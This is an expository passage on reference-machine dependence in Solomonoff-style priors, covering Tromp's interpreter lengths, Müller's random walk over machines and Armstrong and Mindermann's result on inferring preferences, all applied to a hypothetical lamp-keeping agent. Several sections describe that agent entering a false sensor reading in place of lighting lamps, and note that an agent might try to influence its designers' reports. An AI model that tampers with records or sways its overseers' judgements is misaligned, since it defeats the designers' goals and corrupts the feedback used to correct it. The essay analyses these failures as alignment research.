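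Tromp also wrote a 124-bit interpreter in binary lambda calculus for combinatory logic, a related language that has no variables and builds everything from two functions, S and K. For comparison, he cites a universal Turing machine by the physicist Roger Penrose that takes 5,495 bits to describe in its own code. Tromp attributes this length to the irregular control tables of Turing machines, which have no simple encoding in bits and are therefore complicated to decode.

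Interpreters that connect these languages to ordinary programming are longer. Tromp, in *Binary Lambda Calculus*, gives an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight instructions. The IOCCC, a contest for obscure programs in C, hosts a 650-byte C interpreter for binary lambda calculus. Justine (2022) describes a 383-byte one that runs on an ordinary computer. The table compares these lengths, and that of a full-featured Lisp written in binary lambda calculus, with some of the locating costs already estimated.

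| Quantity | Kind | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Air rather than thermometer in one room | Lead between bridges | 3 |
| Sensor record rather than lamps | Lead between bridges | 20 |
| One person, by Hutter's numbering | Address | 111 |
| Combinatory logic in binary lambda calculus | Interpreter | 124 |
| Binary lambda calculus in itself | Self-interpreter | 210 |
| Combinatory logic in itself | Self-interpreter | 263 |
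| A cubic metre and a second | Address | 326 |
| A Planck-scale cell | Address | 817 |
| Brainfuck in binary lambda calculus | Interpreter | 829 |
| Brainfuck in itself | Self-interpreter | 1,269 |
| Binary lambda calculus on an ordinary computer | Interpreter | 3,064 |
| Binary lambda calculus in C | Interpreter | 5,200 |
| Penrose's universal Turing machine in itself | Self-interpreter | 5,495 |
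| Full-featured Lisp in binary lambda calculus | Interpreter | 163,654 |

The length of each self-interpreter in this table measures how complicated a language is by its own standard. This gives only a rough idea of how hard it might be to describe the language in another one of similar power. These lengths are not invariance constants. The constant between a machine and itself is zero, because a machine needs no interpreter to run its own programs.

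Each of the true interpreters covers only one direction, but the bound on differences needs the sum of both. Tromp leaves the other direction for Brainfuck "as an exercise for die-hard Brainfuck programmers". For C, the other direction would require a C interpreter written in binary lambda calculus. The figure for Lisp suggests that this interpreter would be very long, although much of that Lisp's length comes from features that a bare universal language doesn't need.

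All these lengths are also upper limits, because someone may find a shorter program. Tromp's interpreter for combinatory logic took 536 bits when he first translated it into combinatory logic itself. Better translation rules reduced it to 275 bits, and a more compact way of handling recursion reduced it to 263. He conjectured that 210 bits was the minimum for a self-interpreter in any binary form of the lambda calculus, but Justine reports one of 170 bits, so the conjecture is false if the two programs do the same job. The length also depends on which functions are built in. *Combinator Golf* describes a version of combinatory logic with six basic functions instead of two, whose self-interpreter takes 236 bits.

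Constants of this size appear even when we don't change machines. Tromp's program for combining the descriptions of two objects into a description of the pair adds 657 bits on the machine he describes. For a world-model and its bridge, this is about twice the number of bits needed to specify the location of a cubic metre and a second. But the 657 bits are the same for every bridge, so they cancel when we compare bridges.

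### Whether the constants are small

These interpreters are fairly small next to a complete hypothesis, but not next to a locating cost. The 5,200-bit interpreter in C is between 3 and 33 per cent of the length Hutter guessed for a program for known physics. Only the interpreter for combinatory logic is clearly shorter than the 326-bit address of a cubic metre and a second. The interpreter for Brainfuck is two and a half times as long as that address, and the one in C is sixteen times as long.

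These constants are enormous next to the differences between bridges. The sensor record's 20-bit lead is guaranteed only if the interpreters in both directions together take fewer than 20 bits, or about two typed characters. The shortest interpreter in the table takes six times that in one direction alone. Even the 146-bit advantage imagined earlier for a simulated observer can't be guaranteed. Subtracting the 124 bits for combinatory logic leaves fewer than 22 for an interpreter of the lambda calculus in the other direction, and the best interpreter Tromp found for combinatory logic, written in combinatory logic itself, takes 263 bits.

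The theorem does settle some comparisons, because some differences in program length are far larger than any plausible constant. No plausible machine could make a many-worlds branch address of 10^26 bits shorter than a direct record of one moment of experience, or make the 10^39-bit record of a brain's lifetime shorter than a program for physics plus a locating program. The broad argument for two-part programs therefore depends very little on the reference machine, but the choice between two bridge rules that point to the same room may depend on it entirely.

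### How loose the bound is

A defender of the locating-cost prior can fairly object that the bound describes the worst case and can be extremely loose. Suppose V flips some of the first million bits of every program according to a fixed random key, then runs the result on U. An interpreter for V on U has to contain the key, so it is about a million bits long. Yet every U-program corresponds to exactly one V-program of the same length with the same output, so every object has the same complexity on both machines. The interpreter lengths in the table therefore don't show that complexities differ by that much between machines.

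Much of the disagreement between realistic machines may also cancel. Suppose V lacks an instruction for looking up positions in a world-model, and adding one takes 60 bits. In the lamp example, the lamp bridge rises to 190 bits and the record bridge to 170, so the record bridge still leads by 20. An instruction that shortens one bridge more than the other can change the ranking. If V also had a built-in way to detect light that saved the lamp bridge 25 bits, the lamp bridge would lead by 5.

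The cancellation is exact when V describes both bridges so much more briefly than U does that the shortest U-program for each begins with the interpreter for V. Each bridge's shortest program is then c₁ bits longer on U than on V, so the lead is the same on both machines. But a 200-bit interpreter can't be part of a bridge's shortest program if that program is only 110 or 130 bits long. For short descriptions, the program constructed in the proof is longer than the one we already have, which is why Delahaye and Zenil consider the dependence on the machine worst for strings shorter than the implementation of the language.

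There is only a little evidence that reasonable machines agree. Tromp gives the sizes of several functions in both of his languages, so we can compare how much shorter one function is than another on two machines that nobody designed to favour a particular answer.

| Function | Lambda calculus (bits) | Combinatory logic (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Return the input unchanged | 4 | 8 |
| Loop forever | 18 | 20 |
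| Make a recursive function | 25 | 35 |
| Interpret combinatory logic | 124 | 263 |

The order is the same in both columns. This is mildly encouraging, although the functions differ so much in size that most pairs would have been hard to reverse. The closest pair is looping forever and making a recursive function. Looping is 7 bits shorter in the lambda calculus and 15 bits shorter in combinatory logic. The gap therefore changed by 8 bits, and a change of that size in the other direction would have reversed the ranking.

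The extra length of programs in combinatory logic also looks far from constant. It ranges from 2 to 139 bits and is by far the largest for the longest program, because combinatory logic tends to need several extra symbols wherever a lambda program uses a variable. If one machine doubled the length of every short program, bridges of 110 and 130 bits would become 220 and 260 bits long. Their ranking would stay the same, but the odds between them would change from 2^20 to 2^40.

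Tromp's shortest program for the prime numbers in binary lambda calculus takes 167 bits, and a well-known Haskell program for them takes 23 characters, or 184 bits. The 17-bit gap is far smaller than any plausible Haskell interpreter. The comparison is a little generous to both programs, since they present the primes in different formats and the Haskell one calls standard library functions. Although 17 bits is a small disagreement about a single object, an unshared disagreement of that size would nearly erase the sensor record's 20-bit lead.

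Delahaye and Zenil looked for agreement across whole families of machines. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and all 256 of the simplest cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to their neighbours. They counted how often each family produced each short string of zeros and ones. Simple strings should come up more often, as they do under the universal prior. For strings of three symbols, the two families gave similar but not identical rankings. When Delahaye and Zenil pooled strings that are mirror images of each other, or that turn into each other when 0s and 1s are swapped, the rankings matched exactly.

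Pooling leaves only three groups of three-symbol strings, however, and two random rankings of three things match one time in six. The experiment also compares averages over many tiny machines, while an agent has to use a particular universal one. The frequencies agree much less than the rankings do. The most common string came up about 145 times as often as the rarest among the Turing machines (about seven bits), but only 8 times as often among the cellular automata (three bits). An agent that picks the best bridge could ignore that discrepancy, but one that averages over bridges would give the lower-ranked ones very different weights depending on which machines' frequencies it used.

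## Attempts to single out a natural reference machine

Comparing existing languages can't rule out a machine designed to favour one bridge. In the lamp example, one stored program turned the record bridge's 20-bit lead into a 110-bit deficit. A machine can be designed this way to favour any bridge, so anyone who wants to rank bridges by locating cost has to explain why some universal machines are acceptable and others aren't.

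### A one-bit code for any bridge

Take any universal machine U and any bridge b*, however silly. Define a new machine R by two rules:

R(0) = b*, and R(1y) = U(y) for every program y.

Like the machine in the lamp example, R is universal. It describes b* in one bit and every other bridge in one bit more than U does. The other bridges therefore keep their order and relative odds, but b* now ranks first. Half of all random inputs begin with 0, so b* has more than half of the total weight and outweighs the other bridges combined, even if the agent averages.

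Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, applies this construction to a string of a million coin tosses. The string's weight is about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine and more than 1/2 on the rigged one. Müller finds the first answer clearly better, but algorithmic information theory treats all universal machines equally and so gives no grounds for preferring it.

A stricter definition of universality doesn't exclude R. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) distinguishes Solomonoff's requirement that a universal machine run any other machine's programs unaltered after a fixed prefix from Kolmogorov's weaker requirement that an optimal machine's shortest descriptions exceed any other machine's by at most a constant. R meets Solomonoff's requirement whenever U does. Some writers choose a particular machine and encoding, and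 others call the choice "usually irrelevant" because most inequalities in the field hold only up to an additive constant. Ignoring the constant is reasonable for those inequalities, but not for comparing two bridges, whose description lengths differ only by an additive constant.

### Grue

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same difficulty for ordinary language. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two statements imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

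Whether green is simpler than grue depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", we need to mention a date to define grue. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would need the date to define green, as "grue if examined before the date, bleen otherwise".

A machine's built-in instructions are like a language's basic vocabulary. On an ordinary machine, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, but on a "gruesome" machine it is longer.

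Value bridges can be gruesome too. Suppose a bridge counts the lit lamps until the end of 2030 and the dark ones from then on. If the plain lamp bridge takes 130 bits on an ordinary machine, and the date and the switch add 30, the gruesome bridge takes 160, and the plain one gets about a billion times as much prior weight. But on a machine with a built-in test for light that reverses at the end of 2030, the gruesome bridge takes 130 bits, and the plain one takes 160 because it has to undo the reversal.

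Examining emeralds after the date will show which prediction was right, but the lamp-keeping agent has no such test. Its only evidence about value bridges is the utilities it calculated under its old world-model, and nothing it sees in 2031 will show that dark lamps don't count. A rigged machine can therefore do lasting damage to a ranking of bridges even where its damage to predictions would be temporary.

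### Agreeing on a standard machine

One remedy is to accept a machine only if some standard machine has a short interpreter for it. Hutter's version, the "short compiler assumption", holds that for any two natural systems, a single short program on one can interpret all the programs of the other. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* uses this to test machines for bias. If a machine has a built-in bias towards some complex string, the standard machine's interpreter for it has to contain that string, so the interpreter can't be short. Assembly language is one candidate for the standard. A programmer can invent a language in which "print j" produces a long stored string, but the string reappears in full when the program is compiled to assembly.

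This test works well against a machine rigged for a million-bit string, but it is far too coarse for bridges, whose programs are shorter than the interpreters for machines that aren't rigged. On a standard machine, an interpreter for a machine rigged for the 130-bit lamp bridge needs only slightly more than 130 bits, whereas Tromp needed 210 bits to interpret binary lambda calculus in itself and 829 to interpret Brainfuck in it. A limit high enough to admit Brainfuck would also admit a machine rigged for almost any bridge of up to 800 bits. Smaller biases are even harder to exclude. The built-in light detector that reversed the result of the lamp example saved only 25 bits, so an interpreter for the machine that includes it might need only 30 or so.

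The *Treatise* concedes that there is no consensus on which machine should be the standard, and that looking for the most natural machine to define naturalness is circular. It argues that having a fixed reference point matters more than having the best one. That is sensible for predictions. For bridges, a standard would at least give everyone the same ranking, but the 20-bit difference between the lamps and the record would then depend on a convention chosen for reasons unrelated to the lamps.

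*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) revives this idea. It proposes a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would converge on because it stands out, and lets them keep their favourite languages by adding interpreters to a personal store of background information. The small constants in its theorems then depend only on the shared machine, and the influence of the personal store appears as an explicit term in the bounds. This lets two people who disagree see where their disagreement comes from, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. As the paper observes, a finite personal store can be written into the description of another universal machine, so people with different stores may rank bridges as differently as they would without a shared machine.

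*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a mismatch between reference machines, in which a predictor is trained on data drawn from one machine's universal prior and tested on data drawn from another's. The guarantee on the predictor's average error keeps the same form for every environment and sequence length. But a hypothesis's weight can rise by a factor of up to 4^c, where c is the invariance constant, and the constants in the guarantee grow exponentially with c. If c is 10 bits, 4^c is about a million. If c is 124 bits, the length of Tromp's interpreter for combinatory logic, 4^c is about 5 × 10^74.

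### A random walk over machines

Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine. He proposed weighting every universal machine by how easily other machines emulate it, then averaging the machines' priors with those weights. The rigged machine shows why this might work. Making it behave like the ordinary machine takes one bit, but making the ordinary machine behave like the rigged one takes about a million. If machines keep turning into each other at random, they should rarely turn into the rigged one, so it should get very little weight.

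The walk starts at some universal machine. After reading one bit, the machine treats the rest of its input in some definite way, so it now behaves as a possibly different machine. At least one of the two bits leads to a machine that is still universal. If both do, the walk moves to one of the two machines by coin toss, and if only one does, it moves to that one. The new machine then reads a bit, and so on. The walk goes straight from the rigged machine to the ordinary machine, because reading a 0 would leave a machine that can only print the stored string. If the share of time the walk spends at each machine settles to a fixed value, those shares form a stationary distribution and don't depend on where the walk started.

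A stationary distribution would have fixed the ranking of bridges as well as of predictions, because every string would have had a single weight that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine. Müller proved that none exists for the set of all universal machines. The proof constructs an endless chain of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Each Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. Every machine in the chain is universal, since the right number of zeros always leads to the ordinary one. But the walk's chance of leaving the chain halves at each link, from 1/2 at M₁ to 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃. The chance that it never leaves is

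(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289.

So about 29 per cent of the walks that reach M₁ never come back. Since a walk from any universal machine can reach M₁, the long-run share of time spent at each machine is zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine in it mostly emulates slightly altered copies of itself.

Smaller sets of machines can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine resets to one chosen machine whenever a certain string of bits appears in its input. Because the walk keeps returning to the chosen machine, that machine has a weight of at least 2^(−n), where n is the length of the reset string in bits. With a two-bit string, that is at least a quarter of the total. But the distribution still depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and string.

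### Renaming

Müller's second argument bears more directly on bridges. Suppose we rename the outputs of every machine in a set using the same computable one-to-one exchange of strings. The renamed machines emulate each other exactly as the originals did, with prefixes of the same length, so any weighting based on emulation gives each renamed machine the weight of its original.

Renaming strings also shows that the set of all universal machines has no stationary distribution. The set contains every renamed version of every machine, so each string would have to be as probable as infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities can't add up to one. If a smaller set has a stationary distribution, the renamed set has one too, with the probabilities moved to the new names. Suppose we write the lamp bridge and the record bridge as strings and choose a renaming that swaps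 only those two. If the record bridge is 2^20 times as probable as the lamp bridge in the original set, the renamed set reverses that ratio.

The renaming isn't always contrived. Müller considers the microstate of a box of gas, which we can write in many data formats, for example with the positions first or the velocities first. Each format gives the same microstate a different string and possibly a different complexity. We have the same choice when we write down a world-model. If the states of the building are written with the agent's memory first, the record bridge only has to read the first few bits, while a format that begins with the lamps favours the lamp bridge. An unusual format may make the world-model longer, but that extra length is part of K(w), which cancels when we compare the two bridges.

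Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the constants that depend on the reference machine must fail. His theorems prove this only for weightings based on emulation, and his case against other approaches is a good argument from analogy. A criterion not based on emulation, such as how easy a machine is to build from gears or transistors, could distinguish a set of machines from a renamed copy of it. Anyone using that criterion would then have to explain why ease of construction should determine what an agent values.

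Putting a prior over machines and averaging doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that these two-level priors, provided they include all the universal machines, form the same class as the ordinary universal priors. Choosing the weights for the average therefore amounts to choosing a machine. The paper does derive a condition on natural machines from this result. If some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, the weights its members give to other universal machines can't be arbitrary.

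Another response is to rely only on results that don't depend on the choice of machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) discusses a theory of what an observer should expect to see next, and counts as the theory's predictions only those that are the same for every universal machine. Some predictions meet this standard when sequences are long, but no ranking of bridges does, because a suitable choice of R can put any bridge first.

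However, some decisions don't need a ranking. If electricity is free, the lamp-keeping agent loses nothing under either bridge by lighting 100 lamps instead of entering a false "100", so it can light them whatever the weights are. The bridges differ on a false "101", so the agent must choose weights in that case.

### Whether rigging takes prior knowledge

The *Treatise* also objects that nobody could build a rigged machine without already knowing the string it favours. It compares such a machine to a computer with some long, arbitrary number wired into its hardware, and calls the problem a "philosophical nuisance" confined to pathological cases. The chance that a designer would favour a particular million-bit string by accident is about 2^(−1,000,000), which is a good reason not to worry about rigged predictions of long and complicated sequences.

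A designer can, however, introduce a bias of 20 or 30 bits without thinking about bridge rules. Most programming languages have short instructions for reading a number from a memory address, and none has a short instruction for finding lamps. That could give the sensor record an unintended advantage in every familiar language. The advantage is uncertain because in a world-model made of particles the memory is made of particles too, and a program has to find it before reading it.

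The *Treatise* also proposes giving the machine all our background knowledge, y, before counting bits. A prediction then continues a very long sequence and becomes nearly independent of the machine. For a bridge, the corresponding quantity is K(b | w, y). If y includes an engineering textbook, the description of a lamp may become much shorter. However, R can ignore the textbook and still produce b* from a single bit, so background knowledge can shorten the descriptions of both bridges without preserving which one is shorter.

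Prior knowledge in the reference machine also isn't obviously a fault when the machine is used to specify goals. Storing the answer to a scientific question in the machine would be cheating, but the designers of the lamp-keeping agent already know what they mean by a lamp, and they could pass that knowledge on by giving their machine a short code for lamps. However, they would then be ranking the bridges themselves, and the machine would just be a complicated way of recording their ranking.

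### Physics as evidence for a language

Some people who reason with the universal prior prefer familiar languages because the known laws of physics look short in them. Hutter's guess of about ten pages of code for the standard model and gravity is typical. They argue that if a Python-like prior would have given our universe a high probability, we should adopt that prior.

But people in this universe designed these languages, and they included arithmetic and arrays because these had proved useful, often in physics. The inhabitants of a universe with quite different laws would presumably design languages in which their own laws looked short, and could make the same argument for those languages. We should therefore expect our physics to look short in Python whether or not Python has any special standing. Finding that physics was just as short in a language designed without any influence from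 physics would be stronger evidence, but someone would still have to choose that language.

Changing a prior in response to evidence is also odd, because evidence is supposed to change only the posterior. If programs that begin with a Python interpreter predict well, ordinary updating will raise their weight on any other machine, without a switch to a new machine.

This kind of updating helps bridges a little. Suppose the best world-model contains an interpreter for a Python-like language. Since K(b | w) takes the world-model as given, a bridge program can call that interpreter by using a few bits to specify its location. The shortest program for the bridge is then at most a few bits longer than it would be in the Python-like language. Success in physics can therefore limit the program length of every bridge that is short in that language, but it can't prevent the reference machine from giving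 one particular bridge an even shorter description. There is also no reason for a particle physics program to contain a routine for recognising lamps.

### Accepting the choice

We could also accept that the choice is subjective, as Solomonoff came to do. Sterkenburg notes that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a computable weight function over hypotheses, which puts the universal prior in the same position as any other Bayesian prior. For predictions, this weakens the prior's claim to objectivity, but people who begin with different weights can still learn from the same evidence.

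Evidence can't distinguish between bridges that fit all of it, so the subjective choice of reference machine permanently settles their relative weights. That choice would reflect the designers' wishes only if they knew which bridges it favoured. A designer who picks a language for its good documentation hasn't expressed any opinion about lamps and sensor records, so subjectivity can be a problem for goals as well as for facts, even though the goal was the designers' to begin with. Designers who did know which bridges a machine favoured could set the weights directly and leave out the machine.

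Dai has considered a more radical reading, on which an observer's weight measures how much we care about that observer, not how much the observer exists. His example is a mind running on a computer two atoms thick, which could be split into two thinner computers that each run the same mind. UDASSA gives the thick computer twice the weight of a thin one. Suppose someone living on the thick computer can either move to a thin one or stay and let a fair coin decide whether to shut the simulation down. If the weight measures existence, the two options are equally good, which few people would accept. If it measures caring, we can decline to care about thickness. Dai adds that human values may be complex, in which case there is no reason for the measure of how much we care to be as simple as possible.

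On this reading, using an unusual machine is never a mistake. This has strange results for predictions. An agent whose machine gives a short code to worlds where the sun fails to rise tomorrow would prepare for that, and we could say only that it cared more than we do about people in such worlds. The reading is more plausible for observer bridges, where the problem is how to weigh different people or copies, since we do have to decide how much each of them matters.

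Treating the weights as a measure of how much the agent cares gives up too much for value bridges. An agent that gives the sensor record a million times the weight of the lamps would then care mostly about the record, and it would make no error when it enters a false number. Its designers wanted it to light the lamps, but they could say that it had mistranslated their goal only if the weights were meant to be right about something other than the agent's own preferences.

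## Which disagreements between machines evidence removes

Defenders of the universal prior often accept that the choice of machine matters at first, but argue that data will correct a bad choice. Two people who reason on different machines, even if one is gruesome, should make almost the same predictions once they share enough observations. This convergence reply rests on theorems, some of which also bound the number of mistakes. It works well for predictions and for most observer bridges, but it doesn't help the lamp-keeping agent, whose two bridges predict exactly the same observations.

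### Why predictions merge

Two universal priors can disagree by an enormous factor, but each dominates the other, so any event with positive probability under one has positive probability under both. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this is enough for agreement in the long run. Suppose that every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q, and that both are updated on the same data. Then, with P-probability one, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks to zero, even for events that depend on the whole infinite future.

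The theorem needs probabilities that add up to one. A universal prior's probabilities add up to slightly less, because some programs stop printing, so people rescale them before applying the theorem. A second argument assumes that the process generating the data is computable. Both priors then dominate its true probabilities, so both sets of predictions approach the truth and therefore each other.

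*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* shows why the weights must not be zero. Someone who spreads belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens gives "exactly 100 per cent" a prior probability of zero, and a million black ravens leave it at zero. If they instead put half their belief on that proportion and spread the rest evenly, a hundred black ravens raise its probability to 99 per cent. A universal prior gives some weight to every computable proportion, so no choice of machine permanently rules out a simple law.

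The choice of machine can still delay the discovery. If the machine gives "all ravens are black" a weight of only 2^(−20), it takes about a million black ravens for the law to reach even odds with the spread-out alternative. The evidence for one hypothesis over another, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the data. Seeing n black ravens therefore supplies log₂(n + 1) bits in favor of the law. Each raven adds less than the one before, because the spread-out alternative also gives a higher probability to the next raven being black as more black ravens are seen.

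### Counting the mistakes

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives a short proof that the total error is finite. Take an infinite sequence that a program can generate, and let K be the length of its shortest program, so that its prior weight is 2^(−K). Let p_t be the probability that the predictor gives to the symbol that actually appears at step t. Multiplying all these probabilities together gives the probability of the sequence so far. This never falls below 2^(−K), because the correct program always contributes that much. Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p,

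Σ (1 − p_t) ≤ −ln(p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …) ≤ K ln 2 ≈ 0.69 K.

For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the shortfalls add up to at most 69, however long we watch. The same product at least halves whenever the predictor gives the true symbol a probability of one half or less, so the predictor can make at most 100 such bad guesses. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states this loosely, saying that the number of errors is on the order of the sequence's complexity.

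The reference machine affects this bound only through K. Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter is 829 bits long. If the shortest program is that much longer on another machine, the predictor may make up to 829 more bad guesses, which is very few over a lifetime of observations.

A similar bound covers random processes. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* measures the gap between predicted and true probabilities by the squared Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between their square roots. The expected sum of these distances over all time is again at most K ln 2, where K is now the complexity of the process. The chance that the sum exceeds this bound by 10 or more is below one per cent.

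### "Almost surely" and "eventually"

A fair coin could land heads forever, but the probability of this is zero. A theorem that holds "almost surely" may fail on such sequences, as long as the exceptions together have probability zero. Sterkenburg notes that any two universal predictors have some sequences on which they never come to agree.

*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) proves that some universal prior fails to converge to the true probabilities even on a sequence that is typical of the process generating it. A sequence is typical in this sense if a universal prior never gives its opening stretches more than a fixed multiple of the probability that the process gives them. The paper leaves open whether every universal prior fails on some typical sequence. The result is a weak objection to the convergence reply, because Bayesian convergence theorems in general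 allow exceptions of probability zero.

The short run is a bigger problem. The error bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. On the gruesome machine, a predictor may be correct until the date in the definition of "grue" and then predict a blue emerald. After that date, it may favour another gruesome hypothesis with a later one. The bound guarantees that such mistakes will eventually stop, but the evidence available at any point can't show that the last one has already happened.

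The reply also assumes that the reasoner can use the universal prior itself and will see the relevant data. Computable approximations need not converge, and an agent that chooses its own actions may avoid the observations that would correct it.

### Odds that never change

Updating adds the evidence, in bits, to one hypothesis's existing lead over another. If both always give the data the same probability, the evidence is zero bits and the lead stays at the value set by the choice of reference machine. This is consistent with the merging theorem, because the theorem concerns the total probability of each observation, which doesn't depend on how weight is divided between hypotheses that make identical predictions.

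Suppose two copies of the lamp-keeping agent use different reference machines. The first uses the original machine, on which bridge B (to the sensor record) has a 20-bit advantage over bridge A (to the lamps), so it starts with odds of about a million to one for B. The second uses the machine with the built-in light detector, on which A has a 5-bit advantage, so it starts with odds of 32 to one for A.

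Both agents have the same world-model and the same observer bridge, so they give the same probability to every camera reading. Even after a thousand years, the first agent's odds are still a million to one for B, and the second's are still 32 to one for A. If they can either light 100 lamps or enter a false "101", the first agent enters the number and the second lights the lamps. They do this whether they pick one bridge or average over both.

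*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* proves that someone who acts on the universal prior's predictions will lose only slightly more than someone who knows the true probabilities. But that loss depends only on the prediction and the symbol that follows it. The designers of the lamp-keeping agent care about the lamps, and a dark building with a false record can produce exactly the symbols the agent predicted.

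### Which bridges observation can test

An observer bridge implies what the agent will see, so observation can usually test it. In the invented figures for Cai, Hypothesis B began 18 bits ahead of Hypothesis A. Suppose each hypothesis allows a one per cent chance of misreading a colour, split evenly between the two wrong colours. If A is true, each correct reading on which the two disagree favours A by log₂(0.99/0.005), or 7.6 bits, so three such readings overturn B's lead.

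Observation can't distinguish between two observer bridges that point to exact copies of the agent if the copies' experiences will always match. The relative weights a reference machine assigns to those bridges therefore never change, but they don't affect what the agent should expect to see. The weights do matter if one bridge points to a copy in a simulation that supplies accurate data until some crucial moment. Everything the agent sees before that moment provides zero bits of evidence about whether it is in the simulation, so what it expects next depends on the machine's initial weights.

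A value bridge implies nothing about what the agent will see. To get evidence about it, we have to assume a link between utility and something observable, for example that the designers are usually right when they say how good a situation is.

### How much a label is worth

Given that assumption, a labelled case is a situation together with the designers' verdict on it. It is informative only if the bridges disagree about the situation. Suppose 60 lamps are lit but a broken camera has left "0" in the record, and a designer says whether the situation is good. If the verdict has probability e of being wrong, a correct one favours the correct bridge by log₂((1 − e)/e) bits. The table shows, for invented error rates, how many correct verdicts with independent chances of error would remove B's 20-bit lead.

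| Evidence | Chance of error | Bits per case | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful yes-or-no label | 1% | 6.6 | 4 |
| Ordinary human judgement | 10% | 3.2 | 7 |
| Hurried human judgement | 30% | 1.2 | 17 |
| Label giving a number from 0 to 100 | 1% | 13.3 | 2 |
| Label on a case where the bridges agree | Any | 0 | No number is enough |
| Tampering with the sensor, without a label | None | 0 | No number is enough |

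The numerical label is worth more because a random error would rarely produce the exact number that the correct bridge gives.

Tampering with the sensor makes the bridges disagree, but the world-model already predicts its effects on the lamps and the record, so observing those effects gives no evidence about whether the lamps or the record matter. Somebody has to judge the result. The agent may already have such a judgement if the camera once failed and the old world-model, after the agent learned of the fault, gave a utility based on the lamps. Designers can also label imaginary cases. For example, they can say today that a dark lamp in 2031 will be worth nothing, which removes the bridge that switches to dark lamps at the end of 2030.

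These figures are optimistic, because people's errors are often correlated. Suppose there is a one per cent chance that the designers misunderstand the question and would favour A every time even if B were correct. A thousand verdicts for A then have a probability of at least one per cent under B, so they can supply no more than 6.6 bits of evidence for A. They can overcome a 20-bit lead only if the chance of such a shared misunderstanding is below about one in a million.

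Labels also favour an unwelcome third bridge, which assigns each situation whatever number the designers would report. It fits every label, including the mistaken ones, so no label can count against it. An agent that adopted it might try to influence the reports. To exclude this bridge, the agent has to separate what people want from what they say and do.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and plans

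In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a preference for short programs can separate a person's reward function from their planner. The reward function scores the person's actions in each state, and the planner, which contains all of the person's skill and biases, turns any reward function into behaviour. To give the learner every advantage, they assume that it already knows what the person would do in every possible state. It therefore can't learn anything from further observation, and has to choose among the planner-reward pairs that reproduce this behaviour.

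Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce the observed behaviour. Consider a caretaker who lights the lamps each evening but sometimes forgets. The natural account is that she wants the lamps lit and has an imperfect memory. Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions give four others:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless of reward.
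- Her only reward is for doing exactly what she does, and her planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Doing exactly what she does is the only thing she is penalised for, and her planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- She wants the lamps dark, and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives.

The first three accounts are degenerate, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that they are almost as short as any fitting pair can be. They take the shortest program for a pair that fits, run its planner on its reward function to obtain the behaviour, and wrap the behaviour in one of the three forms. If the language can express these operations in at most c extra bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. Reversing the signs of both parts of the natural account gives the fourth, so those two also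 differ by at most c bits.

The intended account can therefore beat these rivals by at most c bits, where c covers a few instructions such as "negate" and "take the maximum". Armstrong and Mindermann give no figure for c. If c were 30, a lead of that size would be well below the invariance constant for realistic languages, so a change of machine could reverse it. They acknowledge that someone could rig a language to favour the intended pair. They restrict their result to "reasonable" languages and note that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

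If an agent averages reward functions across accounts, a difference of a few bits can decide whether it ends up with the right goal or its exact opposite. Suppose the natural account leads the reversed one by two bits. Leaving other accounts aside, the natural account has 80 per cent of the weight, so the average reward function is 0.8R − 0.2R = 0.6R and the agent still wants the lamps lit. If another reference machine puts the reversed account two bits ahead, the average is −0.6R and the agent wants them dark.

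### Replies to the theorem

The theorem limits how much shorter the intended account can be than the degenerate ones, but it doesn't show that the intended account is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. They argue that a realistic planner has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views about what counts as a bias also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time, so behaviour alone may not determine those views.

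One critic replied that the intended account could be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case the degenerate accounts would have to contain it and would be slightly longer. The critic added that the same argument would count against simplicity in physics, where we could replace any theory with an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that happens. Defenders of the theorem answered that physicists mainly need to predict events, while someone who wants to help a person must also separate that person's wants from their mistakes. They also argued that the intended pair contains information about biases that nobody has found a simple way to derive from behaviour.

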